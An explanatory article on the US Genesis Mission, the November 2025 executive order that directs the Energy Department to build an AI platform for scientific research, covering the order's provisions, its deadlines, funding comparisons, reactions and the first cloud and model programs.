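# The Genesis Mission: the US executive order on using AI for scientific discovery, and its first year

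## Background: the Energy Department, its laboratories and AI in research

The Genesis Mission is a United States government program to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363, and the Department of Energy (DOE) leads it. DOE's main task is to join federal supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one system, the American Science and Security Platform. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research in ten years, according to the DOE press release that announced it, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the mission. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), coordinates the other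 agencies.

### Why the Energy Department

The department's name dates from the oil crises of the 1970s, but its laboratories are a generation older. In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to design and produce an atomic bomb. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and by the end of the war it had spent $2.2 billion, according to a short Department of Energy history. The work needed large, secret sites where many kinds of scientists and engineers could share equipment, and those sites became the first national laboratories.

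In 1946 Congress moved the wartime atomic laboratories from the army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. For more than a decade afterward, the commission built a network of laboratories around particle accelerators and other machines so large that only the federal government would pay for them, according to the Department of Energy's *History* of its science office. The laboratories acquired advanced computers in the same way, along with large instruments that outside scientists could use.

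In 1974, during the energy crisis, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it both developed and licensed nuclear power, and moved its research to a new energy research agency. In 1977 President Carter signed the act that combined more than 30 federal energy functions, including that agency's, into DOE. The new department therefore inherited nuclear weapons design and particle physics along with fuel and electricity policy.

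The 1977 act also separated management of the weapons laboratories from that of the general-purpose ones. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a part of DOE, now manages the weapons laboratories. The Office of Science, called that since 1998, funds basic research at the laboratories and at universities. It is the country's largest supporter of basic research in the physical sciences. By DOE's account, the office pioneered remote access to supercomputers for civilian researchers and created the Human Genome Project.

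DOE now has 17 national laboratories and roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. Three of its supercomputers rank among the fastest anywhere, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing. They are El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. All three are exascale machines, which can each do more than a quintillion (10^18) calculations a second. Slides from Idaho National Laboratory put the combined speed of DOE's supercomputers at over 4 zettaflops, or 4 × 10^21 calculations a second, on about 230 megawatts of power. That total counts low-precision arithmetic, which suits AI but is too coarse for many physics simulations, so it is not comparable with the exascale ratings. The slides do not list which machines the total covers, so it may also include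 some still on order.

The laboratories also run what DOE calls user facilities, shared instruments that outside researchers can use. Some are light sources, which produce intense X-rays for studying the structure of materials and proteins, and others are particle colliders. These instruments generate enormous amounts of data, which are a large part of the case for giving DOE the Genesis Mission. Rick Stevens, head of computing at Argonne, told a DOE advisory committee in 2024 that the department would first have to reorganize the data into formats fit for training AI, according to the American Institute of Physics's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). DOE has assigned this work to one of the mission's five teams, which are drawn from the laboratories. The other four handle infrastructure, models, the chosen research problems and partnerships, according to the Department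 of Energy.

### How AI enters research

An invented example with round numbers can illustrate the main techniques. A chemist wants a better battery electrolyte, the liquid that carries charged atoms between the electrodes. It must still work at −40 °C.

A *surrogate model* is a model trained to approximate the output of a simulation in a small fraction of the time. Suppose a physics simulation takes ten hours to estimate how fast the charged atoms move through a candidate liquid. The chemist simulates 2,000 liquids, trains a neural network on the results, and uses it to estimate the answer for a million more at a hundredth of a second each. The estimates take less than three hours in total, while simulating the same million liquids would take ten million hours of computing. The chemist still runs the full simulation on the best hundred or so, because a surrogate can be badly wrong about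 liquids unlike those in its training data.

That surrogate can be used for only one question. A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Scientific foundation models learn from data such as molecular structures, laboratory measurements and simulation results, rather than the text used to train chatbots. A chemistry model that has learned general patterns from millions of molecules might need only a few hundred measured electrolytes to predict freezing points, while a model trained from scratch would probably need many more.

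An *agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps with tools. Here the chemist gives it the goal and access to the simulation software. The agent picks a mixture, writes the input file, submits the job and reads the output. If a run crashes, it changes a setting and tries again. It then moves on to the next mixture. A graduate student would otherwise do much of this work by hand.

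All of that happens inside a computer. In an *automated laboratory*, robots carry out experiments that software has chosen. They measure out the salts and solvents, mix them, cool the sample and record how well it conducts.

Together, these parts form a "closed loop". A model proposes a hypothesis, for example that a certain salt in a certain solvent will still conduct at −40 °C. Simulations or surrogates screen out the weak candidates, the automated laboratory tests the rest, and the measurements go back into the model as new training data before the next round. The phrase was part of the mission from its first day. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), refers to a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform", and Gil promised to link DOE's facilities, data and computers into "one closed-loop system".

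Failed experiments are valuable in such a loop because a model trained only on good electrolytes has little basis for predicting which ones will fail. But researchers seldom publish failures. In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, a July 2026 memorandum on research budgets, Kratsios and Vought (2026) asked agencies to reward scientists for sharing negative results and laboratory records that they would otherwise abandon.

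The slowest step limits how much AI can speed up each round of research. If the simulation takes 10 hours and making and measuring the sample takes 48, a surrogate that cuts the simulation time to almost zero shortens the round from 58 hours to about 48, or by 17 percent. Any large gain requires faster laboratory work, which is why plans for AI in science so often include robots. The loop also suits some fields better than others. A robot can mix hundreds of electrolytes, while testing a new fusion reactor design may require building a reactor.

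### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mainly to executive branch agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them (Richards, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service, 2021), but long practice treats the power as part of the office. An order has the force of law only if it rests on proper authority (*Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service, 2014).

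For the Genesis Mission, the president can tell the energy secretary to put AI ahead of other work, meet deadlines, and pool computers that DOE already runs, because existing law leaves these choices to the department. But an executive order cannot override statutes, such as those on privacy or export controls. A later president can also revoke the order without Congress, which makes it a weaker foundation than an act of Congress for a program meant to run ten years.

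Money is the harder limit, because an executive order cannot create an appropriation, which is money that Congress has voted for a stated purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* explains that, under the Constitution, funds leave the Treasury only through appropriations made by law. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), makes all its provisions subject to existing law and available appropriations. McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (2025) reported the day after the signing that the order committed no funding. DOE could begin with what Congress had already voted for its laboratories, computers and AI research, so long as each use matched the purpose of the appropriation, but anything much bigger needed new appropriations from Congress.

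### The forerunners

Little in the mission was new in November 2025. In 2020, during Trump's first term, DOE proposed the Integrated Research Infrastructure, a national network of scientific computing resources, and the Biden administration carried it forward. The trade publication insideHPC called the Genesis Mission a rare case of policy surviving from Trump to Biden and back to Trump (*DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis Mission’ Research Platform*).

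A closer forerunner is FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology). David Turk, then deputy energy secretary, announced it in May 2024 and asked the audience to imagine a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", as Axios reported in *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). The Department of Energy followed with a roadmap in July, proposing in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to prepare its data for AI, build energy-efficient AI supercomputers and develop foundation models for science. The Genesis Mission includes nearly all of these proposals.

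Stevens, one of FASST's architects, had already outlined to the advisory committee what the plan would require. He gave 11 examples of foundation models, from particle physics to the electric grid, and estimated that each would take about 100 people to develop and evaluate. In all, DOE would need about 2,000 more staff. He said building the models could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, so other research would need new machines. Once the models were built, DOE would need capacity for about 200,000 researchers a day. These were one advocate's rough estimates, but they give a sense of the plan's scale, which the 2025 order does not do for its own.

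Stevens also addressed the objection that AI companies could do this themselves. He said DOE had talked to them, and they were interested but could not afford to train their consumer models on so much scientific data. Part of his argument has since weakened. When the Genesis Mission began eighteen months later, its website listed Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia among its collaborators, according to insideHPC. The part about data and laboratories has held up better, since most of DOE's instruments have no commercial equivalent.

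FASST never received its own funding. DOE could pursue it only with existing appropriations, and for fiscal year 2025 the department had requested $455 million for AI-related projects of all kinds. Utility Dive reported that Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill in July 2024 to put the initiative into law with $2.4 billion a year for five years, more than five times that request. The bill would have authorized the spending, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) shows that a committee approved an amended version, which was sent to the full Senate on 21 November 2024. That Congress ended six weeks later without passing it, and AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the bill as defunct. The name FASST disappeared after the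 Biden administration left office.

The Trump administration addressed AI in research in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, a list of recommendations to agencies on subjects ranging from chip exports to school curricula. Its section on science begins with experimentation as a bottleneck, since AI predictions "are of little use if scientists cannot also increase the scale of experimentation" (AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan therefore called on DOE, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and others to invest in automated laboratories that scientists can operate over the internet. It also proposed that federally funded researchers disclose the non-sensitive datasets their AI models use, and that NSF and DOE set up secure computing environments for restricted federal data.

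Most of the early follow-up on science came from NSF. The foundation opened a competition worth up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories, and put $75 million, alongside $77 million from Nvidia, into open AI models for science, according to the House Science Committee. At the same time, the administration's budget request to Congress would have added AI funding in many NSF directorates while cutting those directorates by 40 to 75 percent overall, as Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science*. DOE's part of the plan grew into the Genesis Mission, which McKenzie described as a significant expansion of the plan's proposals for scientific datasets.

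The last forerunner of the Genesis Mission was a White House budget memorandum of 23 September 2025, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025). The White House tells agencies each year which research to favor in their next budget requests, and this memorandum put AI and quantum science first. Agencies had reason to pay attention because Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget. He and Kratsios asked for AI that accelerates scientific discovery, structured datasets to train it, and more facilities that run experiments autonomously. They did not propose a single platform or put DOE in charge of one. They also could not promise money, because Congress sets research budgets, as McKenzie noted in *AI and Quantum Among Top White House R&D Priorities for FY2027* (2025).

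By July 2026, Kratsios and Vought had issued a successor to the 2025 memorandum, telling agencies to treat the Genesis Mission as a central research priority in their requests for fiscal year 2028. The executive order cites the 2025 memorandum as the guide to which fields the mission's research problems should cover. All six fields named in the order, from advanced manufacturing to semiconductors, have counterparts in that memorandum.

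## What the order of November 2025 requires

Executive Order 14363 fills five pages of the Federal Register and has seven sections. Section 1 gives the president's reasons for the order, and sections 2 to 6 assign the work, mostly to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. Section 7 limits the earlier sections with legal provisions found in most executive orders.

The main reason section 1 gives for the order is a race for global dominance in AI. The White House fact sheet gave another, that scientific progress has stalled since the 1990s although research budgets have soared. One of its examples, a decline in new drug approvals, is wrong as a simple count, because the Food and Drug Administration approved 50 new drugs in 2024, more than in all but one year of the 1990s. Approvals per dollar of research have fallen, however. In *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS,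 Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges agree that researchers and money now yield less than they once did, but say the cause is unclear.

### Who is in charge

Section 2 divides authority between two officials. The energy secretary, Wright, carries out the mission within DOE and sets its priorities. He must bring all the DOE resources it uses into one secure platform. He may pick a senior political appointee to run the mission day to day, and he picked Gil. The president's science adviser, Kratsios, provides "general leadership". He issues guidance and coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body for research policy.

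Kratsios has the broader role, but Wright has the laboratories, the computers and a budget. Under section 5, Kratsios convenes the other agencies, helps them align their AI programs with the mission and looks for data they could contribute. He also develops a plan for bringing in their data and equipment, as far as law and funding permit. Section 5 does not let him order an agency such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to hand over a dataset. The plan is also only to encourage contributing agencies to take suitable cybersecurity measures.

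Section 4 contains the firmest instruction to other agencies. Those taking part "shall use the Platform" for research on the mission's chosen problems, within their own missions and budgets. But the order does not name the agencies that must take part. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) mentioned three agencies that Kratsios would coordinate: NSF, NIH and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

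### The platform

Section 3 lists six things that the secretary must provide through the American Science and Security Platform:

- computing power, from DOE's supercomputers and secure cloud services, for training AI models, running them and running simulations
- AI frameworks, including agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate routine steps
- computational tools, such as predictive models, simulations and software that optimizes designs
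- foundation models for each scientific field that the mission covers
- secure access to datasets, including companies' own data, federal collections, open data and synthetic data from DOE's computers
- tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI runs or assists

For the chemist looking for a battery electrolyte, these would cover every step from the first simulation to the robot that mixes the salts, as well as the factory that makes the battery. The secretary must provide all six "to the maximum extent practicable", so the order does not specify how much of each is enough.

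The order does not direct DOE to buy anything. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, points out that its instruction on computing is to identify resources. DOE must list the federal machines, storage and networks available to the mission, the resources industry partners can offer, and partnerships and improvements that could help. Similarly, the energy secretary must review existing robotic laboratories. Lockwood therefore sees the order as redirecting existing investments.

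Combining existing resources is still hard, particularly data. DOE must choose a first set of datasets and models and plan how to standardize them, describe their contents and track where they came from. It must also plan how to add data from universities, other agencies and approved companies. CSIS notes that DOE's own laboratories run on different networks, and that outside scientists who use DOE instruments often store their results at their universities. Large projects also have foreign partners, whose data cross borders. Combining all this takes compatible software, but also legal agreements and trust, which an executive order cannot mandate.

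### The research problems

Section 4 requires the secretary to list at least 20 "science and technology challenges of national importance". They must span six priority fields:

- advanced manufacturing
- biotechnology
- critical materials, such as minerals that industry needs and may struggle to obtain
- nuclear fission and fusion energy
- quantum information science
- semiconductors and microelectronics

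The order lists the six after the word "including," so DOE may add others. Kratsios then reviews the list and works with the other agencies to expand it, and DOE must update the expanded list every year.

The White House fact sheet included space exploration, which is not among the six fields in the order, and left out advanced manufacturing, which is one of the six. Cowing (2025), in *Launching the Genesis Mission Without NASA*, complained that the announcements mentioned neither NASA nor space. He was right about NASA but had missed the fact sheet's mention of space exploration.

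Lockwood also argues that the six fields implicitly downgrade basic science. That is a fair reading of the list, which has no astronomy or particle physics and leans toward industry and defense. However, fusion and quantum research include plenty of basic physics, and the Department of Energy named "discovery science" as one of the mission's three aims. The only example the department gave of that aim was the quantum industry, which does little to answer this criticism.

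Ranking the challenges once they are listed is a harder problem. NSF funds curiosity-driven research, NIH focuses on health, and DOE focuses on energy and weapons. CSIS sees no clear mechanism for choosing among these priorities when they compete for time on the same platform.

### Partners, ownership and secrecy

The order asks DOE to work with outside partners that have advanced AI, data, computing power or scientific expertise. In *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, Hendrix (2025) took these partners to include large technology companies. One arrangement the order suggests is the cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract under which a federal laboratory and a company work on a project together. The order also calls for prizes or joint funding competitions to attract companies, and for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships at the laboratories.

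The order leaves the secretary to write the terms of these partnerships, including standard agreements for using data and sharing models. He must also set policies on who owns and licenses inventions, how to protect trade secrets and how to bring results to market. These policies must cover inventions from experiments that AI directed, which is difficult because federal courts have held that only a human can be an inventor under patent law. If an AI agent picks an electrolyte and a robot makes it, DOE's policy may have to determine whether the chemist, the laboratory or the company that supplied the agent has any claim. The order sets no deadline for this work.

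The order requires DOE to vet everyone who seeks to use the platform and to apply "uniform and stringent" data and cybersecurity standards to outside collaborators. These collaborators must also comply with the rules on classified information, privacy and export control. Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology and technical data to foreigners, and can apply to a foreign researcher working inside the United States. The platform must meet federal standards for cybersecurity and supply chain security.

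All these safeguards concern who can access the computers, data and results. The order does not require anyone to test the AI models or agents for errors or dangerous abilities. Yet its plans include agents that direct physical experiments, where a mistake could ruin equipment or injure someone. The closest it comes to such a requirement is the review of robotic laboratories, which must cover the "technical and operational standards" they need. DOE can still test its models, and existing laboratory safety rules continue to apply.

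A trained model might also reveal sensitive information despite access controls. CSIS warns that foundation models trained on sensitive federal data could leak knowledge with military uses, and finds no framework in the order for balancing security against openness. Sokhansanj, an expert Sarah Scoles interviewed for *Scientific American*, feared that faster synthetic biology could produce roadmaps to bioweapons, and suggested that DOE spend some of the mission's resources on countermeasures and cybersecurity. The order allows such spending but does not require it.

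### Deadlines and qualifying phrases

The order counts its deadlines from the day of signing, 24 November 2025, except for Kratsios's review, which starts when he receives DOE's list.

| Time allowed | Last date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Energy secretary submits a list of at least 20 challenges |
| 30 days after receiving the list | 22 February 2026, if DOE uses its full 60 days | Kratsios reviews the list and coordinates an expanded one |
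| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Energy secretary identifies available computing, storage and networks |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Energy secretary identifies the first data and models, and plans how to add more data |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Energy secretary reviews robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Energy secretary seeks to demonstrate an initial operating capability on at least one challenge |
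| One year | 24 November 2026 | Energy secretary submits the first annual report to the president |

Most of these tasks produce a document. Only the 270-day deadline requires a working system, and its wording is the least demanding. The secretary must "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability, "consistent with applicable law and subject to available appropriations". DOE would still have complied if it made a serious attempt and failed, or if it lacked money it could lawfully spend on the work.

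Some early summaries made the requirement firmer than it is. For example, Power Magazine's *DOE's 'Genesis Mission' Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity* listed the 270-day task as "demonstrate", leaving out the order's "seek to". The order also does not define "initial operating capability" or set a minimum number of users. The phrase comes from military procurement, where it means the first version of a system that its users can put to work. FedScoop (2026) reported that DOE played a recorded demonstration of the platform at a Washington event on 22 July 2026, 30 days before the deadline.

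The phrase "subject to available appropriations" occurs six times, and section 7 applies the same condition to the whole order. Legally, the condition adds little to the constitutional limit on spending, but in practice it prevents anyone from reading an instruction as a promise of funds. For example, if an agency's appropriation does not cover the cost of moving its records onto the platform, the instruction to use the platform does not oblige the agency to find the money elsewhere.

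The order sets no budget. The only cost it assigns is that of publishing the order itself, which DOE must pay.

Outsiders cannot enforce the deadlines, because Section 7 creates no right enforceable in court against the government. The main oversight is an annual report to the president, sent through Kratsios and the director of the Office of Management and Budget. It must describe how well the platform works, how far the laboratories have joined it, who uses it, what research it has produced, what the partnerships have achieved and any further authority DOE needs. The order does not require DOE to publish the report or send it to Congress. It also sets no numerical target; the goal of doubling research productivity comes from DOE's press release.

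### The comparisons with the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Section 1 calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but does not compare costs. Officials also drew comparisons to the Apollo Moon program. Wright invoked both programs, and the White House described the mission as inspired by Apollo's legacy. Kratsios told reporters that the mission was the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*.

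The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. We Are The Mighty's *This WWII aviation program was more expensive than the Manhattan Project* converts that to roughly $36 billion in 2026 money, and Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* gives a range of $30 billion to $50 billion, depending on the conversion method.

Apollo cost far more. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts spending between 1960 and 1973 at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. That conversion uses a NASA price index for aerospace projects, which has risen faster than consumer prices. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* converts a narrower NASA total of $19.4 billion to $98 billion in 2008 dollars. With ordinary inflation since then, that would be around $150 billion.

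The order itself committed no money. Eight months later, the White House published *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Taken at face value, $5 billion is about a seventh of the cost of the Manhattan Project and 2 to 3 percent of Apollo's. The gap is wider relative to the size of the economy. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of gross domestic product in their most expensive years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same share of today's economy, which is roughly $30 trillion, would be about $120 billion in a single year.

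The Genesis Mission compares more favorably with the Manhattan Project's research spending alone. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* itemizes $1.89 billion of spending through 1945. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, and a separate heading for research and development account for only $144 million, or 8 percent. Most of the rest paid for the huge plants that produced uranium and plutonium. At the same rate of conversion that gives $36 billion for the whole project, the two research headings come to about $2.6 billion today. A research program could therefore cost much less than the Manhattan Project and still do a great deal of science.

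Kratsios's claim was about resources, which can include laboratories and computers the government already owns. That makes it easier to defend than a claim about cost, but hard to test. The Manhattan Project's 130,000 workers had one task, whereas DOE's staff already had other work when Trump signed the order.

That single task is another difference. The 2009 study was written for Congress, which was hearing energy research compared to the same two programs. It found that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, and that the government was the customer for the result. Energy research had several goals, some of them in conflict, and ultimately had to produce things that companies could sell. The Genesis Mission resembles energy research in both respects. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, later observed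 that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while DOE had by then announced 26 challenges.

Congress also backed the earlier programs. In 1944 its leaders gave the army effectively unlimited funding for the Manhattan Project while knowing almost nothing about its purpose. President Kennedy openly asked Congress to accept "very heavy costs" for a Moon landing, as The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* recounts. Funding for Apollo then grew tenfold in its first few years. The Genesis Mission began without unlimited funding from Congress or a request for it.

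### First reactions

Few early commentators objected to using AI for science. In *The Genesis Mission Marks a Coherent National Push for Faster American Science*, Omaar welcomed the order on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. She argued that China was using AI to shorten its research cycles in materials, biology and manufacturing, and that the mission gave the United States a credible answer. She also argued that faster research would produce more from each federal dollar. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, was also favorable. In *Trump Announces Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI*, its spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, presented the order as support for discovery in fields from health to space.

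Money was the most common worry. *Scientific American* reported that the order came as federal agencies were making massive cuts to research grants. In Science|Business' *As Trump launches the Genesis Mission, experts ask*, Omaar saw "encouraging signs" of support in both parties but said long-term growth would need significant appropriations. CSIS expected building the platform from existing resources to help some research but take funding from other programs and computer time from some scientists. It also warned that budget cuts and departures had already strained DOE's workforce. AI specialists would be hard to replace on federal salaries.

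At a hearing in December, Representative Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, was enthusiastic about the mission but said the administration had proposed cutting the Office of Science by 7 percent, canceled billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists". Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the full science committee, pointed to a July 2025 budget law that was helping to start the mission. According to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), that law provided $150 million for DOE to prepare scientific data and work toward self-improving AI models, and $115 million for AI at the National Nuclear Security Administration. Congress had approved this money before the mission existed, and the funding did not address the cuts elsewhere that Ross had criticized.

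Gil's main argument to the committee was urgency. He said AI models already ran 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, so an adversary that adopted them first could end up 1,000 times better. Speedups that large are plausible when a surrogate model replaces a slow simulation, but not for a whole round of research, which still has to wait for laboratory experiments.

Nature's *Trump's AI 'Genesis Mission'* reported that some researchers doubted that the general AI systems of late 2025 could produce truly fresh insights. It also reported warnings that the systems' flaws made the value of agents unclear. John Wagner, who directs Idaho National Laboratory, was more confident. According to Power Magazine, he said his laboratory had used agents in its work with Amazon to demonstrate capabilities that would shorten parts of reactor design from years to months. Wagner had an interest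 in the mission because it would support his laboratory, and even with a faster design, much work would remain before a reactor was running.

The companies responded mainly by signing up. The collaborators listed at the launch included the large AI companies and quantum-computing companies such as Quantinuum, though *Scientific American* could not establish what each would contribute. Less than a month later, the Department of Energy announced collaboration agreements with 24 organizations. *Nature* identified unprecedented access to federal scientific data as one likely attraction.

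The prospect of companies training on public data made some critics ask who would benefit. TechRadar's *The Trump Administration just launched its own plan for global AI dominance* noted that the order does not contain words such as "humanity", "people" and "citizens", and concluded that it ignores the common good. Those words are absent, but the conclusion overlooks section 5, which requires DOE to structure its partnerships to "maximize public benefit". The order does not explain how DOE should measure that benefit or weigh it against a partner's commercial interests.

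The day after the signing, *Science* published an article by Gil and Kathryn Moler, a Stanford physicist. As McKenzie reported, they wrote that scientists must use AI to produce verifiable results, with data, methods, code and outputs open to public scrutiny. They also urged funding agencies to support open-source models. The order contains no such requirement. Classification and trade secrets could keep many results from the public, and how often will depend on the policies DOE writes.

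Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, told Science|Business that the mission put pressure on Europe, Japan, Canada and India to act. He and 28 other researchers had just called for a multinational AI effort, which he thought would need about $10 billion. The European Union's new program for AI in science was starting with €107 million for 2026 and 2027. The order asks Kratsios to identify opportunities for international collaboration, "to the extent appropriate", but Omaar expected the administration to organize the work at home first.

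Hoos was relaxed about the risks, provided development was open and careful. He compared asking whether AI in science is dangerous to asking the same about mathematics 200 years ago. The comparison is less reassuring for the automated laboratories in the order, because AI, unlike mathematics, could operate a laboratory by itself.

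## The first machines, cloud and models, from December 2025

DOE started the mission with money it already had. On 10 December 2025, sixteen days after the signing, it announced awards of more than $320 million. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) lists four initiatives:

- the American Science Cloud, which is to host AI models and scientific data and distribute them to researchers
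- the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which is to build the models
- 14 projects in robotics, automated laboratories and the autonomous control of large experiments
- 37 "foundational AI" awards for curating existing data and developing reliable models from them

DOE called both the cloud and ModCon cornerstones of the mission, but they received only $40 million and $30 million, together a little over a fifth of the total. The largest single item was $87 million for a general category of AI investments, according to Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy that summarized the awards. Another $126 million went to Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing, which has funded simulation software and the mathematics behind it since 2001.

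Zhang reported that some of the awards came from competitions DOE had opened in 2024. DOE would probably have made those awards without the mission. Part of the money came from the July 2025 budget law and the rest from DOE's other appropriations. All this fits Lockwood's view that the order redirected existing investments. DOE's award list also carried a standard warning that choosing a project for negotiations does not commit the department to fund it.

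DOE described the 14 robotics projects only in general terms. Some use robots to handle samples, as in the battery chemist's automated laboratory, and others use software to run a large instrument, for example by adjusting the magnets that steer a particle beam. Wright had visited Pacific Northwest National Laboratory the week before to commission an automated system for experiments on microbes that live without oxygen, and said it would support the mission. That system was finished before DOE announced any of the awards.

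### The American Science Cloud

The 17 laboratories already share a fast network, ESnet, which also reaches 28 user facilities. Inder Monga, who runs ESnet and is deputy head of the cloud project, says in Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026) that a researcher who wants to use several of these sites still has to deal with dozens of login systems and interfaces. The cloud is therefore mostly a software and policy project. Oak Ridge leads it and shares the $40 million with three other laboratories. Argonne's part is $4 million, according to Papka (2025), who leads the work there. Slides from the American Science Cloud (2025) give a start date of 1 October 2025, almost eight weeks before the order, and an initial term of 12 months.

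Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* describes the cloud as a system that "federates rather than centralizes", which means that each laboratory keeps its own data and computers, instead of moving them to a new data center, and gives the others access on common terms. One reason is the size of the data. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about 22 hours to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link, even if nobody else is using it, so it is often easier to send the AI model to the data.

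Suppose the battery chemist works at Berkeley and has X-ray images of a failing electrode. Similar images are stored at Argonne, and the best computer for the job is at Oak Ridge. The chemist logs in once, and the cloud's identity system verifies the chemist's identity and permissions for the other laboratories. A central register lists the Argonne images and their location. The chemist then submits a job to Oak Ridge through an interface that is the same at every computing center. The network moves only the files the job needs, and the results come back to Berkeley. Without the cloud, the chemist would have to learn of the Argonne images by word of mouth, then apply for two more accounts and rewrite the job for an unfamiliar machine.

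Much of this worked in a basic form by May 2026. In *Intro to AmSC for HEP*, Childers (2026) told particle physicists that they could log in, search the register, transfer data and run jobs remotely at computing centers at Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Argonne. They could also use commercial AI models through a gateway. Remote file handling was still limited, and only people at DOE laboratories could log in. Four months later, the cloud was open only to approved teams from DOE's research competition, according to the American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

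Several parts of the cloud are older than the project. The interface for remote jobs comes from the Integrated Research Infrastructure, a network DOE proposed in 2020. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) had also spent years connecting its supercomputers to instruments such as the laboratory's X-ray source. This earlier work makes the quick start more plausible, but it also means the mission is not responsible for everything the cloud can do.

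The most developed example of its use is SYNAPS-I, a project that applies AI to images from DOE's X-ray and neutron sources. Analysis that used to take months now takes minutes, according to Lee, writing for the Advanced Light Source, the Berkeley facility that leads the project. The team demonstrated the system on the cloud in May 2026. If the speedup holds in everyday use, it would most help people running an experiment, who could see a result and change the next measurement while they still had time on the instrument. It does not shorten the experiment or the wait for instrument time.

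Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, was careful to limit what the cloud would impose on scientists. "We do not standardize science", she said in GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). The aim was to make datasets easy to find and keep scientists from building the same tools twice, which is a sensible way to get 17 laboratories to cooperate. But training a model on a dataset is much harder than finding it, and training requires someone to standardize the data.

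### ModCon and the old data

Most laboratory data were collected to answer one question for one team. For example, the files for a set of electrode images from 2014 might contain the detector's readings, while the composition of each sample is in a paper notebook and the temperatures are in a spreadsheet with no units. The detector might also have been out of calibration for one week, which everyone on the team knew at the time. Before a model can learn anything useful from the images, someone has to match each one with its sample and temperature, convert the files to a common format, and correct or discard that week's data. They also have to record where everything came from and check whether trade secrets or export controls restrict its use. Software can do some of this, but the rest needs a person who understands the experiment, and that person may have retired.

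Gil told the House committee that the work would have to go "discipline by discipline and field by field", and called data "the heart of the equation". Congress had taken a similar view in the July 2025 law, which provided $150 million for DOE's AI models, mainly to prepare data. In a request for advice, the Department of Energy (2025) said it would use that law to set up a public-private consortium to curate data from across the laboratories and use that data to develop "self-improving" models. "Self-improving" here need not mean more than the closed loop described earlier. DOE invited comments until 14 January 2026 but selected ModCon five weeks before the deadline, so the replies could influence only later decisions.

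Rick Stevens, who made the case for FASST in 2024, directs ModCon from Argonne. ModCon's *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* lists 12 participating laboratories, and the weapons laboratories coordinate with them. Each model team takes on a scientific problem, and a central staff builds what all the teams need. One of the first "seed" teams is using AI to adapt and speed up major scientific software, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon*.

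The central staff has groups for data preparation, agents, self-improving models, and models that combine text with images and other kinds of data, according to slides from the Department of Energy (2026). It also has a group for evaluation, which the order did not require, and another for security and safety.

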